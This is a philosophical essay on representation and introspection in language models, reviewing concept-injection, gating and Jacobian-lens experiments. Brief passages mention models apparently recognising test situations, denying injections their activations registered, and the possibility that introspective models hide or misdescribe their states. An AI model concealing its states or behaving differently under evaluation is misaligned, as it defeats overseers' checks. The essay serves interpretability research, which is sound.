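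The Rosetta Stone helped scholars read Egyptian because they could already read Greek. If they had known neither language, they couldn't have read either text just by matching the two. Similarly, matching the states of two networks can extend an interpretation from a network that people understand to one they don't, but people need another way to interpret the first network. Matching by an outsider also doesn't make either network treat the other's states as being about the same things as its own. For that, one of the networks, or a larger system that includes both, would have to use the matches in its own processing.

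### Whether the states are about anything

"The Texas features" is a name researchers gave to some numbers based on the texts that activated them. A critic could object that these features are about Texas only for the researchers, just as the numbers in a spreadsheet are about sales only because people use them that way. Bickhard's complaint about encodings would support this objection.

The swap experiments don't resolve this objection. Models can combine facts about Russ and Hay when both facts are in the prompt, although neither person exists. The middle term lets the model combine the facts without being about anyone, as with Millikan's empty thoughts. A network can therefore treat two states as being about the same thing even when that thing doesn't exist.

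A better reply appeals to training, which can give a network's parts functions roughly as natural selection gave hearts theirs. A model starts with random parameters, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct next token in a text more likely. The parts that produce and use the Texas state are there because earlier versions of them helped the model predict correctly. On Millikan's theory, the state then represents whatever must be true for the parts that use it to do their job in the normal way. If the prompt mentions Dallas and the model produces its state for California, it has made a mistake, whether or not a researcher observes it.

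Millikan allows learning as well as evolution to give mechanisms their functions, so it isn't a serious problem for her account that training adjusts a single network instead of selecting among many, as evolution does.

It is harder to say what the function is. Li and Webb, for example, trained networks to complete sequences according to the pattern ABA or ABB, and in some versions each token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role. A network could then do equally well in training by tracking the roles or by memorising which tokens belonged to which role. When the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained with larger vocabularies still followed the rule. The networks that failed were malfunctioning if their function was to track roles, but they did what they had learned to do if it was to track particular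 tokens. We can't tell from the training data alone which description is right.

The same uncertainty affects the Texas state, which may represent Texas or only that the text is about Texas. If nearly everyone who wrote about some small country gave the wrong city as its capital, training a model to predict text would reward it for repeating the mistake. This suggests that such training gives states the function of tracking what people write. But people usually write that Austin is the capital of Texas because it is, so the model's success also depends on that fact, by way of the writers, much as someone who has only heard Feynman's name depends on the people who knew him. Developers often train models further by rewarding correct answers, and the case that the model's states represent the world is stronger when developers check those answers against something other than text.

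If Texas moved its capital tomorrow, a model trained last year would still answer "Austin". Its states would now be wrong if they represent Texas itself, but still correct if they represent what people had written about it.

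## What language models can report about their own states

When asked what it is thinking about, a language model will usually give a fluent answer. Suppose a model completes the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" and then reports that it thought of Texas first. That may well be true, but anyone who knew some geography could have guessed it from the sentence. Models also learn from a great deal of text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model could describe its states convincingly even if the description didn't depend on them.

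A test of self-report has to show that the report would have been different if the state had been. It also has to show that someone with the same text, but no access to the model's activations, couldn't have described the state as accurately.

### When a report counts as introspection

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight criterion under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Some unimpressive cases meet this criterion. For example, a model might infer from its wild last paragraph that its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high. This report counts as introspective because the high temperature made the paragraph wild, which led to the report.

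Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could read the paragraph. For introspection, they require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use without special knowledge of the situation, using no more computation. They then asked models to judge the temperature used to generate text. The models did no better than a random baseline, and no better on their own text than other models did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which proposes a strict test of such privileged access, compares it to knowing that you are hungry without having to watch what you do.

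The stricter criterion is more useful here, because a model that studies its own output learns about its states only in a way that we could too. Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection, like Carruthers's theory, would count such a model as introspecting. But the stricter criterion oddly depends on what outsiders can do. If reading activations became easy and routine, a model might no longer count as introspecting, even though nothing inside it had changed. The words "without special knowledge" are presumably meant to prevent this, but applying the criterion then requires deciding which knowledge is special.

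### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it used information the examples didn't contain.

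The advantage had limits. Models failed to predict properties of their long responses, and they were no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. The training also didn't clearly help on other tests of self-knowledge. The researchers suggest that a model may predict itself by simulating itself, working out what it would answer and then reporting some property of that answer. This would explain the trouble with long responses, which a model can't work out in a single pass through its layers. It would also make the achievement less like introspection. Ben can find out whether a joke would make him laugh by listening to it, without knowing anything about his present state.

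Comparing a model to an outsider has a second problem. If a model predicts itself better than a very different model does, this may only show that it resembles itself more than the other model does. Identical twins might predict each other's choice of dinner very well, just by asking themselves what they would like. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by using nearly identical models as the baseline. They studied 21 open models in two domains, grammar and word prediction, where the probability that a model assigns to a string of words directly measures what it has learned. They concluded that a model's answers to prompts such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" did not predict its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model could.

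Other experiments give a model a trait that no twin would share. Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Lindsey (2026) describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then state the weights fairly accurately without having seen their own choices. Guessing from the text can't easily explain this, but the researchers acknowledge that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves. Ben can similarly say that he is a poor sleeper without introspecting each time.

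### Adding a concept to the activations

The rest of Lindsey's paper, which first appeared in October 2025, is about temporary states rather than lasting dispositions. Lindsey works at Anthropic and could directly change the activations of its Claude models. The main experiment is called concept injection.

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. What remains is a vector **v** that stands, roughly, for bread.
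3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials.
4. At one layer, replace the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It reported no detections in 100 trials without an injection. Here, to "notice" or "detect" a state means only to answer differently when the state is different. The input text was the same with and without the injection, so only the activations could have caused the difference in answers.

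A weak injection usually had no effect on the answer, and a very strong one made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

### When a word merely becomes likelier

The remark about the ocean shows the main difficulty in interpreting these experiments. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to say related words, even if it registers nothing about its own state.

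Suppose a model has begun its answer with "I am thinking about", and the probability that "bread" comes next is 0.1%. The model chooses words by giving each one a score, and raising a word's score by 5 multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. An injection that raised the score for "bread" by 5 would increase its probability to about 13%. Raising the score by 8 would increase it to about 75%, and the model would then usually say, correctly, that it was thinking about bread. But the same injection could also make the model finish "On the way home I bought some" with "bread".

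Lindsey discusses a similar case in which stimulation makes a model say that it is thinking about love. He therefore sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and that influence must not pass through words the model has already produced. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state before reporting it. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition. The evidence comes from asking the model whether there is an injected thought before asking what the thought is about, since a vector for bread would not obviously make "yes" more likely.

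It might do so anyway, perhaps by making the model less sure of everything, and researchers have tried several controls:

- Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Opus 4.1 didn't start answering yes.
- He also considered whether the model claimed a detection just to have an excuse to talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.
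- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked a model whether somebody had injected a thought into a different model, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

The last set of questions produced the most worrying results. With injections at many of the layers tested, the open model Qwen3-235B reported a thought in the other model as often as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, at one injection strength, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed about the cow. It claimed an injection in itself more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that there is a real effect at those layers. But a good part of the raw detection rate evidently comes from a tendency to say yes to strange questions.

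### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald ran the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, another large open model. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a detection in 4% to 54% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Its 4,733 wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts, and 3,542 of them were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant and common things.

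The timing of Qwen's guesses also supports this. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers. Right ones came later, after about 15 words when the concept was injected in an early layer and about 43 when it was injected in a later one. The model seems to have detected that something was unusual, then either given a default answer or kept generating text until the injection made the concept appear in it.

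In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that detect injected concepts. In the open model Gemma3-27B, they found features, which they call gates, that ordinarily promote the answer "no". An injected concept activates very many other features, each of which contributes a little evidence that something has changed. Together these features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes". Naming the concept depends mostly on later layers. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model name the concept.

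| What the researchers did | Noticing | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| Put the concept's word in the model's mouth before the question (Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen) | Rose by up to 11.4 points | Rose by up to 17.7 points |
| Stopped injecting before the model answered (Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen) | Changed little | Fell sharply if the injection was in later layers |
| Returned the gates to their usual activity (Macar and colleagues, Gemma) | Fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | Fell from 57.7% to 46.2% |
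| Added a vector trained to improve reports (Macar and colleagues, Gemma) | Rose by 74.7 points | Rose by 21.9 points |

Lederman and Mahowald call the ability to notice an injection "content-agnostic", and compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up the details. That seems right about Qwen's guesses of "apple", but a little too strong as a general description, because some of the features that carry evidence in Gemma are specific to a subject, such as the geological features that helped with the concept of granite. Gemma also noticed some concepts far more often than others, with a rate of 97% for trees and 0% for monuments.

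A model's reports about its own states also depend on how its developers trained it to talk. Before the later stages of training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The finished model made no false reports but missed most injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%. So the finished model's activations often contained evidence of an injection that the model denied.

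### Whether the model detects an injection or just an oddity

In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "somebody has changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two statements by adding "gaslight" trials, which changed only the text. In these trials, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it.

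When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had to report either an injection or nothing, they often reported an injection in the gaslight trials. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that somebody had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance, mostly reporting an injection, and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

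Singh and colleagues also re-examined an earlier kind of experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. The model could have done this without reporting on its activations, because simple classifiers that used only the sentences' words, before any processing in context, labelled them at least as accurately. In a further control, Singh and colleagues used labels that depended on the activations but didn't match any obvious property of the sentences. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always giving the more common answer.

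This second result is the more damaging of the two, since an outsider could have matched those reports. The gaslight trials show something narrower. Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the requirement of privileged access, because the text alone can't reveal that an injection has occurred. But they argue that access isn't enough. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activations passed some threshold. It would often be right, but nobody would say it was thinking about its own thoughts. They want evidence of a state that represents another state as such, and they hold that even success with three answers wouldn't settle whether a model has one.

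Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the timing of the injection instead. They injected a concept while the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They removed the injection before asking the model about it, so no injection was active while it answered. A trace of the concept remained because a transformer keeps the results of some earlier computations and uses them when processing later words.

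By default, an injection barely changed Qwen's probability of answering "yes", which rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and told the model that it could introspect, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B perform worse. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the change as one to its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change it was detecting.

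In another version, the model had to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled between trials. Perfect accuracy on nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and guessing would give none. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. Qwen picked "programming" almost every time it was correct and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" when they were correct. These figures come from the model's intermediate layers, because the signal weakened before it reached the output.

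The list matters because the model answered with a number, and making the word "death" more likely wouldn't by itself make it choose 7. So the confound doesn't fully explain the naming, at least in this model and for some concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues still don't claim that the model monitors its own states, since the injected representation may simply have persisted and affected the choice.

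### Training models to put activations into words

A model may be able to describe its activations with help, even if it can't do so when asked. Lindsey describes two techniques, by Chen and colleagues and by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, that copy an activation from one prompt into another. The second prompt might be a request for more information about a topic, with the copied activation where the topic would be named. The activation then determines what the model talks about. Lindsey remarks that this tricks the model into analysing its state without being aware of it.

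Other researchers train models to report on internal states. In LatentQA and activation oracles, a language model learns to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Li and colleagues have trained language models to explain their own computations. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa gave models a small amount of extra training in detecting injections. According to Macar and colleagues, the best result was 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming for concepts that hadn't appeared in the training, with no false claims. So such networks can do better than the low rates in Lindsey's experiment. The extra training also made the models less reliable at refusing requests.

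Researchers can easily check a description of information they put into the activations themselves, as in an injection. Descriptions of ordinary activations are harder to check. One check is to compare the description with the text that produced the activation. But activations carry a lot of information about the preceding text, so a decoder might reconstruct that text and base its description on it. To show that its description came from the model's own processing, the decoder would have to outperform a system given only the text, just as the model in Singh and colleagues' control would have had to outperform the classifiers. A second check is to change the activations as the description suggests and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

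A trained decoder also gets its labels from its trainers. Like the scanner that an engineer wired to announce Alice, it would keep using the same labels even if later training changed the activations' role in the model.

### States that are ready for words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does, and then studied what else those states do.

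Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer, at the current word and at later ones. The effect in any single context might be a peculiarity of that context, so they average it over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the activation vector at the layer in question. Suppose that pushing the activations in a certain direction raises the score for "Texas" by 4 in half of all contexts and does nothing in the rest. The average effect is 2, so the lens connects that direction with "Texas". A direction that affected the word in only one odd context would average out to almost nothing. Applying J to a particular set of activations, and then the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words that those activations dispose the model to say.

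At any moment, only a few of these directions are strongly active. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a few of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a request to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In tests of the model's behaviour, it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

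The J-space affects a model's reasoning and behaviour as well as preparing its words. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, the model can go on to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state certain ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. This training improved its behaviour even in conversations where nobody interrupted. Removing the representations that the training had added to the J-space largely undid the improvement.

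This is good evidence that a model reports and reasons with some of the same states. It is weaker evidence that the model knows anything about those states, because the lens selects them by their effect on word choice, the same effect that complicates concept injection. The lens is also a tool for the researchers, and the model doesn't use it. It recognises only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. If the picture is broadly right, though, most of what goes on in a model lies outside the J-space, in states the model isn't ready to put into words.

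### Inspecting, reusing and coidentifying

If a model has something like an inner scanner, it should be able to register changes in its vehicles, and it might do so without identifying what they represent. The gates in Gemma fit this description well. They respond to many different injected concepts and control a yes-or-no answer about whether one was injected. Boghossian argued that inspecting a thought couldn't reveal its content, and a model that detects an injected concept but wrongly calls it an apple comes close to illustrating his point. A scanner could still name contents if training had given it a label for each pattern, as with the decoders.

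Containment predicts instead that if the report reuses the state, it should get the content right without the model having to identify it, and the model would have no reason to notice anything strange. A model that says "I am thinking about love" because a state concerned with love supplies the last word has said something that the state makes true, so Lindsey's example of love looks less like a mere mistake to guard against. Containment also fits the drop in correct naming when researchers stop the injection early, since the state is then less able to contribute to the sentence.

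But the words "I am thinking about" would have a different source. The model might put them before any word its activations made likely, just as a badly connected Monitoring Mechanism would report imaginings as beliefs. A single likely word is also much less than the complete thought in Burge's examples. So these results support the idea that reuse gets contents into reports, but they don't show that models make judgements about their own thinking.

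On Millikan's account, the model must be able to pair the state with other representations of the same thing. It needn't notice an injection or have any concept of a thought. The shuffled list tests this ability quite directly, because the model has to match what remains of the injected concept with a word on the list before it can give the number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' worry that the representation merely persisted is a serious objection to a claim about self-monitoring, but no objection to a claim about coidentifying, since a representation has to persist for the model to pair it with anything. The France example is also a case of coidentifying, if the model really does use one state to answer questions about the capital, the currency and the continent.

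In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, and inserted an unrelated answer, such as "bread", into its response. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. If he had added the vector for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the forced answer, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the forced answer didn't have this effect. Evidently the model compares the word with something in its earlier activations. Adding the vector had the most effect at a different layer from the one that worked best for noticing injections, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

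These results suggest that the accounts describe different abilities, which a single model can have to different degrees. The results don't show which ability produced a given correct answer, since a labelled scanner and a reused state could both lead to "bread". An experimenter could try to distinguish them by repeating Oscar's journey inside a network. She would train the model until texts about snow activated the state it had used for bread, and the model drew conclusions about snow from that state. A scanner that had kept its old labels would still report bread, but a report that reused the state through the same connections as the rest of the model's reasoning should change to snow.

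### What an accurate report would add

Suppose a model correctly reports 20% of injections, as Opus 4.1 did. Zero false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a false-report rate of up to about 3%. If half of all trials contain an injection, a report of one would then be right at least 87% of the time. If only 1% of conversations did, the same report might be right as little as 6% of the time. In either case, a denial would hardly change the probability of an injection. With injections in half of trials, it would lower that probability from 50% to about 45%.

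Better models or extra training could improve these figures. Accurate reports would be useful because asking a model a question takes much less work than building a lens or running a swap experiment. The answers could also help researchers choose which of a huge number of features to examine. And because a report and a probe can go wrong in different ways, agreement between them would be stronger evidence than either alone. That advantage would shrink if developers had trained the model to give reports that matched their probes, because the two would then share mistakes.

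A model's report still can't replace outside checks. Gemma and Qwen both carried signs of an injection but denied it, apparently without intending to mislead. Lindsey points out that a model with real introspective awareness might also learn to hide or misdescribe its states, and that interpretability might then be used mainly to check what models say about themselves.

Even an accurate report would not show what a model's states represent if we were already unsure. Suppose a model reports that it is thinking about Texas, and the report reuses the state that led it to answer "Austin". If we weren't sure whether that state represents Texas or only what people have written about Texas, we would be just as unsure what the model means by "Texas" in its report. Likewise, the model trained on Earth's texts and its duplicate from Twin Earth would both correctly report that they were thinking about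 water, but we couldn't tell from either report which liquid the model meant.
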